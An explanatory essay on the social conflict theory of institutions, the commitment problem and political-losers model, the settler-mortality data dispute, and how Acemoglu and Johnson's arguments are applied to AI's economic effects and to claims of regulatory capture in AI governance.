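# The social conflict view of institutions and the question of whom AI governance serves

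## The 2005 argument that institutions follow power

The social conflict view of institutions is a theory in political economy about why societies have the rules they do. It holds that the groups with political power choose the rules for their own benefit, so a society can end up with rules that keep it poorer than it needs to be. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson did most to develop the theory, and they shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. They gave its fullest statement in a 2005 handbook chapter, *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*.

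The theory was first developed to explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. People now also use it in arguments about AI governance, meaning the laws, official frameworks, company rules and norms that determine how people build and use AI. Acemoglu and Johnson have applied related reasoning to technology, and critics of AI rules similarly ask who writes them and who gains. How much those arguments can show depends a good deal on what the original argument established.

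The three authors take their definition of institutions from the economic historian Douglass North, who called them "the rules of the game in a society". Economic institutions, such as property rights and market regulation, shape people's incentives to work and invest, and also determine how the resulting income is divided. Political institutions, such as constitutions and elections, allocate political power and limit its use.

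Acemoglu and colleagues call economic institutions good when they give a broad cross-section of society secure property rights and fairly equal access to resources. They chose that wording to avoid circularity, since the claim that good institutions produce growth would be empty if "good" just meant "whatever produces growth". The word "broad" matters because secure property rights can be limited to an elite. *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (Acemoglu 2025) gives the example of colonial Barbados, where English planters held their plantations securely while most of the island's people were slaves with no right even to their own labour.

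### Four explanations of why institutions differ

If bad institutions keep countries poor, why don't those countries replace them? Acemoglu and colleagues compare four answers.

The efficient institutions view holds that societies replace inefficient institutions by bargaining their way to the rules that maximise total wealth, whoever ends up holding it. It draws on Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that parties who can negotiate without cost will bargain away the harm they do one another. For example, a farmer harmed by a factory's pollution can pay the owner to cut it. Likewise, if a political rule costs one group more than it benefits another, the two groups can agree to drop it and share the surplus. In 1973, Douglass North and Robert Thomas described even serfdom as an efficient contract, in which serfs gave labour in exchange for a lord's protection.

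"Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth" gives two reasons for rejecting the view that every society already has the best rules for its circumstances. First, nobody can enforce a bargain over political power, a problem at the core of the paper's own theory. Second, if the view were true, differences in rules could not explain why some societies are rich and others poor, and the paper concludes from the evidence that they do.

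The ideology view attributes bad institutions to honest mistakes. People disagree about what is good for society, and some of them turn out to be wrong. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson give this view some weight because they find it hard to explain Julius Nyerere's policies in Tanzania without his belief in socialism. But they doubt that it can explain why bad rules last. North Korea's leaders may have sincerely believed in the late 1940s that communist policies would be better for the country. By the 1980s the policies had plainly failed, but the leaders kept them. British colonists set up slave plantations in the Caribbean but protected property rights in places like the northeastern United States, where they settled in large numbers, and it is hard to attribute that contrast to a difference in beliefs.

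The North Korean case is less useful as a general test because it relies on decades of failure having made the harm obvious. When a rule is new and nobody yet knows its effects, sincere error and self-interest can be hard to tell apart.

On the incidental institutions view, institutions are by-products of history that nobody chose for their consequences. The sociologist Barrington Moore, for example, traced democracy, fascism and communism to class coalitions and how each country had organised its farming. Other scholars trace weak protection for shareholders to the French legal codes that many countries happened to adopt. The authors reply that keeping an inherited institution is still a choice. Japan after the Meiji Restoration and Turkey under Mustafa Kemal remade their legal systems when their rulers wanted to.

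That leaves the social conflict view, which holds that the powerful knowingly choose the rules that benefit them most, even when those rules make society as a whole poorer. Efficient rules can still result if they happen to suit the powerful, but bad ones can persist even when everybody knows they are bad.

The 2005 chapter credits North's 1981 chapter on the state as the first systematic development of this view in economics. North modelled rulers as self-interested and argued that "transaction costs" would keep them from choosing the property rights best for society, but he never made clear what those costs were. Marxist historians such as Maurice Dobb and Robert Brenner had described feudalism as a way to extract income from peasants. Dependency theorists, including Immanuel Wallerstein and Walter Rodney, argued similarly that rich countries had arranged world trade at the expense of poor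 ones. The 2005 chapter adds a specific account of why the winners and losers cannot strike a deal.

### How power makes rules and rules make power

The model runs in a loop, and two slow-moving things drive it: political institutions and the distribution of resources.

Political institutions give people *de jure* power, such as a vote, a public office or a crown. Resources give them *de facto* power, the ability to get their way whatever the constitution provides, for instance by hiring soldiers or bending political institutions to their purposes. *De facto* power also comes from acting together, as in a strike or a revolt, but the 2005 paper concentrates on wealth because it has no satisfactory theory of when groups manage to act together. The two kinds of power together determine which economic institutions a society gets. Those institutions determine how fast the economy grows and who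 holds its resources in the next period. Whoever has power now also shapes the next period's political institutions, which combine with the new distribution of resources to determine who has power then.

The loop tends to repeat itself, since the rich use their wealth to keep the rules that made them rich. Breaking it takes a shock, such as a new technology or a change in trade. The paper's main example is seventeenth-century England. Atlantic trade enriched merchants and gentry whom the king did not control, and their money paid for armies that could beat his. After the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the merchants and gentry moved power from the crown to Parliament instead of settling for better policies. They knew that *de facto* power fades, and that a constitution might outlast the alliance that won the war. Augusto Pinochet followed the same logic in Chile. He took power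 by force in 1973 and rewrote the constitution in 1980 to lock in the army's position for the day when it could no longer threaten a coup.

Banking provides a less violent example that is closer to the kind of rule-making AI governance involves. The economic historian Stephen Haber compared Mexico and the United States, which both began with local banking monopolies that shared their profits with government. American states competed for people and investment, and by 1850 nearly all had dropped property requirements for voting. Voters who wanted credit forced states to open banking to competition. Mexico under the dictator Porfirio Díaz faced neither pressure. Around 1910 the United States had roughly 25,000 banks and Mexico had 42, two of which held 60 percent of the assets.

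Acemoglu and colleagues concede that restricting entry could in principle have served the public, since markets need rules. They conclude that it did not because Haber and Noel Maurer studied who got the loans and found that Mexican textile mills with personal ties to banks were less efficient than their competitors, yet grew faster and survived longer.

### Why the powerful do not choose the bigger pie

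Even a purely greedy ruler ought to prefer a rich country to a poor one, because protecting everyone's property would let the economy grow and leave more to tax.

Bargains over political power face a commitment problem because whoever holds power cannot bind their own future conduct. Two businesses can sign a contract because a court backed by the state will enforce it. When the bargain is about who controls the state, no outside body can enforce it. A dictator can promise to respect property, but once people have invested, nothing stops him from taking what they built. Likewise, citizens can promise to pay the dictator a pension if he steps down, but once he has gone they have no reason to keep paying. People sometimes keep such promises without outside enforcement if both sides value the future relationship enough, but the authors think political futures are usually too uncertain for that.

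The end of white rule in Rhodesia shows that a group losing power may try hard to protect itself through institutions, and that those protections may do little to help. In the 1979 negotiations the white minority, 2 to 3 percent of the population, secured a fifth of the seats in the legislature for seven years and a ten-year ban on land reform. Robert Mugabe's government removed the reserved seats in 1987, at the first opportunity, and amended the constitution in 1990 to allow land redistribution.

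Acemoglu and colleagues derive three mechanisms from the commitment problem, and call them hold-up, political losers and economic losers.

Dictatorship creates a hold-up problem, in which people do not invest because they expect the ruler to seize their returns. The ruler also loses from this, and could solve it by giving up power, but would then lose the income that power brings.

Political losers are power holders who block a beneficial change because they could lose their position. Growth usually helps a ruling elite by leaving more to tax, but it may also enrich the elite's rivals or gather discontented workers in cities. The authors' best evidence is the resistance of two nineteenth-century monarchies to railways. By their account, Russia built only one line under Nicholas I (1825–1855), for the court to travel between Moscow and St Petersburg, and reversed its policy only after defeat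 in the Crimean War. In Austria, the Emperor Francis refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Acemoglu also quotes the Habsburg official Friedrich von Gentz, who did not want the masses to become well-off and independent: "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

Economic losers are people who block a change because it would cut their incomes. Economists had written a good deal about them, usually citing the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed mechanical looms (Acemoglu and Johnson have since read their motives differently). The authors nevertheless rank this mechanism lowest. They argue that a group strong enough to stop a change is also strong enough to let it happen and then take a share of the gains. If the group blocks the change anyway, it must expect to lose its power along with its income, which makes it a political loser. The history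 fits this argument reasonably well. The Luddites had no power and failed to stop the change they opposed. English landowners had plenty of power but did not use it to block change, even as their rents fell after 1870.

The argument assumes that a powerful group has a workable way to take its share of the gains from a richer economy, an assumption Acemoglu has since given more attention. If the available taxes are too crude to redistribute those gains, even an elite that does not fear losing power may prefer to keep its monopoly.

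### The political losers' calculation

Acemoglu also reduces the political-losers mechanism to a short formula. An elite that blocks a new technology or reform receives C in every period. If it allows the change, it receives A, which is more than C, but with probability p it loses power for good from the next period on and then gets only B, which is less than C. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the elite values the next period relative to this one.

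Blocking is worth C / (1 − δ) in total. Allowing the change is worth A now, plus the discounted mix of the two possible futures:

A + δ[(1 − p)A + pB] / (1 − δ)

Multiply both by (1 − δ) and the comparison becomes C against A − δp(A − B). The elite therefore blocks when

δ > (A − C) / (p(A − B))

The numerator is what the elite gains each period by allowing the change, and the denominator is what it would lose by falling from power, multiplied by the probability that it falls.

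As a hypothetical example, let A = 12, C = 10 and B = 6. If the chance of losing power is 0.5, the threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 6), or 2/3. An elite with a discount factor of 0.9 blocks the change, because blocking is worth 100 and allowing it is worth 93. An elite with a discount factor of 0.5 allows the change, because allowing it is worth 21 and blocking is worth 20. If the chance of losing power falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 2 / (0.2 × 6), or about 1.67, and the elite never blocks because no discount factor exceeds 1.

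Patience therefore makes things worse, because the elite's potential losses lie in the future. Economists normally expect the opposite, that people who care about the future will welcome investment. Acemoglu infers that reform may come more easily when rulers feel secure than in turbulent times.

The inequality leaves out the gain to everyone else. A change could double the income of the whole population without altering the elite's decision, as long as A, B, C and p stayed the same. Also, p can only be the elite's own estimate, so rulers who exaggerate the danger will block changes that would have done them no harm. Because beliefs affect the decision in this way, the conflict and ideology views are less distinct in practice than in theory.

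Elites can also take a middle course and adopt the technology in a form they can control, perhaps by increasing surveillance or reserving the new business roles for insiders. They gain less but face a lower risk. Acemoglu mentions Egypt, where generals became business owners. In the invented example, suppose a controlled version yields 11 instead of 12 and cuts the risk to 0.1. For the elite with a discount factor of 0.9, this version is worth 105.5, more than either blocking the change or allowing it freely.

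### When to expect better rules

From these mechanisms Acemoglu and colleagues derive four conditions under which economic institutions that benefit most people become more likely:

- Other power holders can check those in charge, for instance through a separation of powers.
- A relatively broad group holds power, and it includes the people with the most important investment opportunities.
- There is little for power holders to extract from everyone else.
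- The reform does not threaten the incumbents' own position.

The conditions can conflict. Checks and a broad base of power, once in place, are good for institutions, but introducing them threatens incumbents. The paper's examples of success therefore often involve a king losing a war.

### The evidence, and the fight over settler mortality

The cleanest comparison is between North and South Korea, which shared a language, a culture and a climate and, by one estimate, had about the same income per head when they separated. By 2000, income per head was $16,100 in the South and $1,000 in the North. The authors admit that this is one case, and an extreme one.

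For a larger sample they turn to European colonialism. Among former colonies, the places that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer today, a pattern they call the reversal of fortune. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), an urban share five percentage points higher in 1500 is associated with an income per head about a third lower five centuries later. The reversal concerns places rather than their original inhabitants, many of whom did not survive colonisation in the now-rich regions. Countries that Europeans never colonised show no such reversal. The authors' explanation is that Europeans set up extractive institutions where there were wealth and people to exploit, and protected property where they settled in large numbers.

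The better-known and more disputed evidence comes from a paper the three published in 2001. Rich countries might have good institutions because they are rich, so the three looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago and could affect incomes today only through those institutions. They chose the death rates from disease that European settlers would have faced. Where malaria and yellow fever killed newcomers, few Europeans settled, and colonial powers built institutions to extract resources. Places where settlers faced higher death rates tend to have weaker property rights and lower incomes today.

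Albouy (2012), in a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, examined the paper's death rates one by one. Of the 64 countries, 36 had rates borrowed from elsewhere. Six, including Angola and Uganda, had rates from French campaigns in western Mali. Sixteen Latin American countries had rates based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match a French military campaign in Mexico. The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who die of disease much more often. The paper used campaign rates more often for countries that are poor today, which biases the result toward its hypothesis. After Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and adjusted for the type of source, the estimated link between mortality and property rights fell from 0.61 to 0.35 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

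Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in a reply also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, objected that this meant discarding almost 60 percent of the sample, even though doctors, armies and life insurers of the time had left plenty of information. They found at least ten errors in how Albouy had classified campaigns. They also showed that the link survives most of his corrections if mortality is capped at 250 deaths per 1,000 a year, so that a few epidemics cannot drive the result. They acknowledge an exception for his very smallest samples.

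The Nobel committee of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mostly sided with the authors. It calls the mortality data "sometimes sketchy" but notes that the core results hold without Africa, where much of the dispute lay. Albouy had already replied that without Africa only 13 countries have mortality rates of their own, and that Canada, New Zealand and the United States drive the result. The committee is more worried that settlers brought skills and education as well as institutions, and that those could have made their colonies rich directly. Perfect data would not remove this objection. The committee advises taking the precise estimate "with a grain of salt".

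The dispute continues. In *Extraordinary Machine*, the economics blogger Maia Mindel (2026) describes new criticism from *The Economist* in August 2026 and a re-examination by Joe Francis, who sides with Albouy. Albouy seems to be right on the narrow question of the mortality data, because the result depends too much on which death rate one assigns to which country to support a precise estimate.

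Problems with the mortality data hurt the theory less than one might think, because the data bear on whether institutions make countries rich. They provide little evidence about who chooses institutions or why, and the commitment problem and the political losers' calculation do not depend on them. The blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) makes the general point that weak data do not refute a theory but leave it as one of several theories that fit the data.

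Losing the mortality estimates weakens one part of the argument, the case against the efficient institutions view. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson reject that view partly because institutions appear to explain so much of the gap between rich and poor countries. Without the estimates, the evidence for this is Korea, the reversal of fortune, and the case histories of kings, banks and railways. The histories are individually persuasive, but they were chosen to illustrate the theory, which is easier than testing it.

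## How Acemoglu and Johnson extend the argument to AI

The best examples in the 2005 chapter are of rulers who kept new technology out. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) covers a case more familiar in rich countries, where the technology arrives and people fight over who gains from it. The book disputes what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity will eventually raise wages. They argue that workers gain only if the technology raises demand for labour and workers have enough power to claim a share.

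The first condition depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Employers pay for what one more worker would add, which can fall even as output per worker rises sharply. Suppose a warehouse replaces 90 of its 100 packers with robots and ships the same number of parcels. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but the warehouse has no reason to pay more for an eleventh packer. Wages can still recover if cheaper goods lead firms to hire for work that machines don't do, or if the technology creates new tasks for people.

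The second condition requires countervailing power, meaning that organised groups such as unions and voters can check those who direct technology. Medieval English peasants had no such power. Farming became more productive between 1100 and 1300, but the gains paid for cathedrals and the peasants got no richer.

The book also gives a large role to vision, the shared idea of what a technology is for, which guides how people build it. Acemoglu and Johnson think the AI industry is too attached to machines that match and replace human intelligence. They would prefer "machine usefulness", which judges a tool by what it helps people do. MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* lists the book's main proposals:

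- tax reform that rewards employing people more than automating their work
- government support for a wider range of research directions
- ownership rights for internet users over their data
- a tax on digital advertising
- repeal of Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from legal action over what their users post

The first two bear most directly on whether companies replace workers. The others are mainly about the wealth and influence of the big platforms.

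### The handloom weavers

The most detailed historical evidence comes from the British cotton industry, which Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) examine in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. Spinning machines put home spinners out of work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked at home on handlooms and prospered from about 1780 to 1800. The economist David Ricardo, who probably formed his views in those years, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

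When the power loom mechanised weaving too, no comparable new occupation appeared. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. In real terms it more than halved, to about a quarter of its peak before 1800. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. Factory jobs were no escape, since real pay in cotton factories also fell by about 10 percent over the same period. In 1821 Ricardo changed his mind in print about whether machinery benefited workers.

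The weavers had little power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining collectively, while factory owners freely agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighbouring mill. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in the Peterloo Massacre.

The timing fits the automation story less well. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. It had 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, 30 percent more than in 1806. Falling pay in a growing occupation suggests overcrowding. Weaving was easy to learn, and people in Lancashire had few other options. The power loom helps explain why pay never recovered, but it probably did not cause all of the early fall.

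Historians disagree more about wages across the economy than about weavers' wages. Estimates of the overall rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the wage series and price index. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer the indices that imply smaller gains. The collapse in weavers' real wages appears whichever leading index is used.

The later work also changes the role of the Luddites. In 2005 they were the standard example of economic losers too weak to stop a change. *Power and Progress* emphasises that some of them objected to how employers used the machines, not to the machines themselves. Cotton spinners had similarly complained to Parliament in 1780 that the poor owned the small spinning jennies, which fitted in a cottage, while the rich owned most of the patent machines that needed a factory. On this reading, some of the resistance was an argument about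 which technology to build and who should control it.

Acemoglu cites a 2022 estimate in which he and the economist Pascual Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation, which affected some groups of workers much more than others. The estimate concerns how pay changed between groups and does not establish that companies could have chosen differently. The book bases that claim on comparisons between countries. Where workers had more power, companies made different technological choices and still competed in world markets.

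### Dividing the pie and changing its size

Acemoglu's 2025 Nobel paper puts the theory of institutions and the theory of technology into one diagram. One axis measures how well off the rich are (owners of capital, managers and highly skilled workers), and the other measures how well off less educated workers are. A curve called the frontier marks the combinations a society can reach with its institutions and technology. A move along the curve usually gives one group more at the other's expense. If the curve shifts outward, both groups can have more, and if it shifts inward, there is less to divide.

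Acemoglu reads recent US history as a move along the curve followed by a change in its shape. Deregulation, weaker unions and better-organised business lobbies first moved the country to a point on the curve that favoured the rich. The new balance of power then led companies to direct their innovation toward automation, which changed the curve's shape in favour of owners and skilled staff.

AI could move the curve in either direction. Tools that let home care workers do more for their patients would make each worker more valuable and increase total output. Excessive automation would do the reverse, most simply when a firm gives a machine a job that people do better. Acemoglu calls the milder version "so-so" automation, and his usual example is the supermarket self-checkout, which mostly transfers work to customers.

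A machine can save its owner money and still make society poorer. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour under a union contract, and her next best job would pay $20 and produce $20 of output. If a machine can do her work for $25 an hour, the firm saves $5 by replacing her. But replacing her uses $25 of resources to free up labour worth $20, so society is $5 worse off overall, and she loses $10.

The paper's model represents vision as a miscounted cost. Developers choose how capital-intensive to make production, a number α between 0 and 1, so as to maximise

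Y − B(1 − κ)(1 − η)Γ(α)

Y is total output and BΓ(α) is the full cost of developing that kind of technology. The term κ stands for subsidies to capital-intensive technology, and η for developers' bias toward it. If both are zero, developers weigh the full cost. If η is 0.5, they count only half of it and automate more than the full cost justifies, just as they would if the government paid the other half.

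### Ideas return to the theory

In 2005 Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson thought ideology too weak a basis for a theory of institutions. Ideas now have a much larger role in the argument. Acemoglu suggests that a biased vision can be worse for total output than biased power. When one group gains power, he writes, the curve typically tilts in its favour without shrinking, whereas an ideological bias toward automation can pull the curve inward. His reasoning is presumably that a powerful group that sees its interests clearly would rather not waste wealth it could take, while a group with mistaken ideas about machines may waste it without noticing.

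This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 theory, in which rulers knowingly make their countries poorer. It is also hard to reconcile with the example of the $30 worker, in which the firm has no mistaken ideas and simply counts its own costs. The contrast seems to hold only for elites that are secure and have an efficient way to take their share.

Some evidence suggests that ideas matter independently of power. Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire studied companies in the United States and Denmark and linked managers' business education to lower wages for employees. But Acemoglu admits that *Power and Progress* discusses ideology without a formal model or econometric evidence. In the AI industry, vision is also hard to separate from self-interest, because the people who believe that software should replace workers often sell it.

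### The dispute over AI's economic effects

Some economists accept the book's account of power but reject its account of AI. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans calls the treatment of power the book's most important contribution. He disputes two assumptions: that AI will bring only small productivity gains, and that employers will take a short-sighted view of what their workers contribute. He points out that programmers' productivity had already risen by as much as 50 percent with AI assistants, and that reorganising a business around AI is so hard that firms will do it only for a large gain. He also argues that the book's own example of radiologists counts against it, because hospitals kept hiring them after AI experts had predicted the end of the profession.

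Gans was right about the first assumption. The radiologists are weaker evidence on the second. According to the book, machines could not yet do the whole job, so we can learn little from this case about what employers will do once machines can.

Another difficulty is knowing which inventions to encourage. The economics blogger Noah Smith reviewed the book negatively, and he recounts in *The poverty of anti-tech thought* that the political scientist Henry Farrell has defended it against him. When a public statement titled "We Must Act Now" called for steering AI to complement humans, Smith recognised the book's main idea but declined to endorse policies he had not seen, as he explains in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu from the left but also finds his proposals too vague.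 The history of cotton shows why it is hard to be precise. An official in 1780 who wanted to protect workers might well have discouraged spinning machines, and so prevented the best two decades in weavers' history.

The most public attack on Acemoglu came in August 2026, when *The Economist* published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*, the article criticised his work on institutions and his low forecast of AI's effect on productivity, and quoted an anonymous economist who accused him of building models to promote failed populist policies. Maliranta (2026), in *Acemoglulla on asiaa*, notes that the harshest claims were all anonymous. The article also criticised *Power and Progress* for linking the cotton gin to slavery. That objection is weak, because the gin is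 a stark example of the book's thesis. It helped the US cotton crop grow from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and the enslaved people who grew much of that cotton did not share in the gains.

Acemoglu said the article in *The Economist* felt like a "hit piece", and the magazine printed a letter from him. Yıldız (2026) reports in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* that he questioned the basis of the criticisms and replied that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, *The Economist* was the unconvincing party. An article in the Dhaka Courier blamed "an AI agenda" at the magazine, but even if that were true, it would not make the productivity forecast any better.

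The forecast comes from Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for tasks making up about 4.6 percent of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66 percent over the decade, which he then lowered a little because later tasks would be harder to automate. In June 2026 he still put the gain at about 0.55 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

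That figure is almost certainly too low. Both inputs came from studies of early AI tools that helped with single tasks. Acemoglu has conceded that he missed "agentic AI", meaning systems that work through long jobs without a person directing each step. If AI instead did 30 percent of tasks and cut their cost by 30 percent, the same multiplication would give 9 percent. The book's claim that AI could not perform essential tasks involving "social interaction, adaptation, flexibility, and communication" is equally outdated, because current models do a good deal of all four.

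Only part of the argument depends on the forecast. The claim that replacing workers shrinks the total depends heavily on machines being mediocre substitutes. If they are excellent substitutes, automation can push the frontier outward, and the case for pro-worker AI as a way to make everyone richer gets weaker. The forecast does not affect the two conditions for shared gains, the claim that companies choose what to automate, or the concern that employers will use AI to watch their staff more closely. Very productive AI arguably makes distribution more urgent, because there is more to divide and workers may have a weaker claim to it.

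### When nobody needs the workers

Ricardo considered the extreme case in an 1821 letter, writing that if machinery could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". AI that could do the same would make the first condition impossible to meet. It would also undermine the second, since workers get much of their power from being needed.

In the Nobel paper's account, democracy emerges because the poor occasionally organise well enough to threaten revolt or serious disruption. The elite can promise them a better deal, but the commitment problem makes the promise hard to believe. Extending the vote makes it credible because it gives people *de jure* power that lasts after the threat has passed. But workers who are no longer needed cannot disrupt much by striking, and a government with automated police has less reason to fear a revolt. The elite would then have little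 reason to make such a promise, or to keep the ones it had already made.

Two works from 2025 develop this worry. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system or general seizing power. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to resist losing it in others, for example when companies spend AI profits on lobbying. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the situation to that of oil states, whose governments can live on oil revenue and so have little reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, avoided this outcome.

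An obvious reply is that voters keep their *de jure* power. Retired people in rich democracies cannot strike either, yet governments are still afraid to cut their pensions. The Rhodesian settlement's guarantees for the white minority soon collapsed, but this precedent is less worrying than it looks because that minority was tiny. People who live by their work are a majority, so nobody can outvote them in an honest election.

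But honest elections are among the things that could be lost. Acemoglu and Robinson modelled in 2008 how elites such as landowners spend money on *de facto* power to counteract democracy, and in their model democratic institutions survive in some cases but not others. The pensioners' example is also only partly reassuring, because the governments that pay them still depend on younger workers. No country has yet tested whether voters keep their influence once the state can do without most citizens' labour. In the United States a century ago, voters did rein in companies as dominant as Standard Oil, with antitrust laws, a federal income tax and more room for collective bargaining. Those companies still needed workers, so the precedent is most useful to voters who act while employers still need them.

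## The case that AI rules serve those who hold power

Many critics of AI governance believe that AI companies largely decide what AI laws contain. The companies have money and access to officials, and they know more about their own systems than any regulator does. If they use these advantages to shape rules that protect their position, the result is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulation toward its own interests.

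The argument follows the 2005 theory, in which resources bring power, power shapes rules, and rules distribute resources. Expertise may matter as much as money in turning resources into *de facto* power, because legislators struggle to write rules for systems they don't understand. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to 12 decision makers in North America and Europe. One of them, a senator, wrote that without interest groups it would be "impossible to consider all of the important nuances". He asks each group who disagrees with it, and discounts the views of any group that hides a major objection. This is a decent safeguard, but it works only if the other side is organised enough for him to find.

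Governments have their own reasons to regulate companies with this kind of power lightly, so the companies need not corrupt anyone. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often rely on powerful corporations instead of constraining them, because the corporations add to national power. Companies can also warn that strict rules will drive development abroad.

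The rules then affect who has resources next. A company that escapes a duty saves the cost of complying, and a company whose rivals cannot afford to comply gains customers. The rules can also change political institutions. The main US example is preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the US think tank CFR. Preemption would block many of them and move future decisions from fifty state legislatures to Congress. The winners of England's 1688 revolution similarly preferred to shift political power rather than win a single policy.

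The parallel is imperfect because AI companies, unlike the rulers in the 2005 theory, do not control the state, including its police and army. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect companies to win a direct fight with a government. It is more useful for explaining why the two sides fail to reach a deal. A company can promise to act safely but cannot bind its future managers, and a legislature that passes a mild rule cannot guarantee that a harsher one won't follow. A company may therefore fight a rule it could easily accept, because it fears what comes next.

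### One argument, several culprits

Only some of the people who reason this way cite Acemoglu and his co-authors. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, start from the idea of a critical juncture in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*, meaning a shock that magnifies small differences between institutions. After the Black Death made labour scarce, lords in Eastern Europe held down workers' pay while those in the West did not, so serfdom hardened in the East and weakened in the West. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to widen differences between countries in a similar way. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, also cites Acemoglu and suggests that early decisions about AI rules may have lasting effects on who benefits. Both works mainly borrow the idea that early arrangements last. Reis reasons similarly but draws instead on the study of how states and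 markets shape each other.

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, makes a similar case from the side of labour and civil society. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that the industry has recast regulation as a barrier to innovation, and that weak rules let a few large firms entrench themselves. The report also criticises the agenda of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, where existential risk crowded out other subjects. It quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who replied that harms already under way "also feel existential" to many people.

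Some investors use the same reasoning against strict rules. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists demanded and bootleggers profited from. He cast safety advocates as the Baptists, and AI executives who want the government to protect them from competition as the bootleggers. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) lists the belief that regulation entrenches incumbents among the core views of what she calls the Tech Right.

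The mechanism is plausible because many compliance costs are fixed. A safety process that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall copies or monitor every user, so a rule that required either would effectively ban publishing weights.

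Legislators can fix the first problem by exempting small developers, as California's 2025 frontier AI law does by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions help large developers of open models less. The people making the argument are not obviously outsiders, since Andreessen's firm is one of the biggest investors in technology and the president of OpenAI funds the same campaign network.

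Other critics worry more about rich countries than about companies. Nagar and Eaves note that the United States and China hold over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are still offline. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the United Nations' advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. Those countries have no formal say in the initiatives and lack the computing power they would need to bargain.

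These critics want incompatible things, and so do the companies. When one large company supports a rule, another is often fighting it, so that support is weak evidence of capture.

### What studies and spending records reveal

For the best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts how industry influences policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen described advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts' main worry, which is closer to AI Now's than to Andreessen's, was that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

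The interviews are good evidence of which channels people close to policymaking consider important. They cannot establish how much those channels changed any rule, since that would require knowing what officials would have done without the pressure.

Spending records are a more exact measure of how much companies lobby, but they don't measure whether the lobbying works. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put the whole digital industry's annual lobbying budget in Brussels at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023.

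AI-related campaign spending in the US quickly exceeded OpenAI's spending on lobbying. Most of it goes through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports, using data from the tracker Tech Influence Watch, that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms. That is about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion in outside spending counted in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, but it is a large amount to spend over the regulation of one industry.

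### Four episodes from 2026

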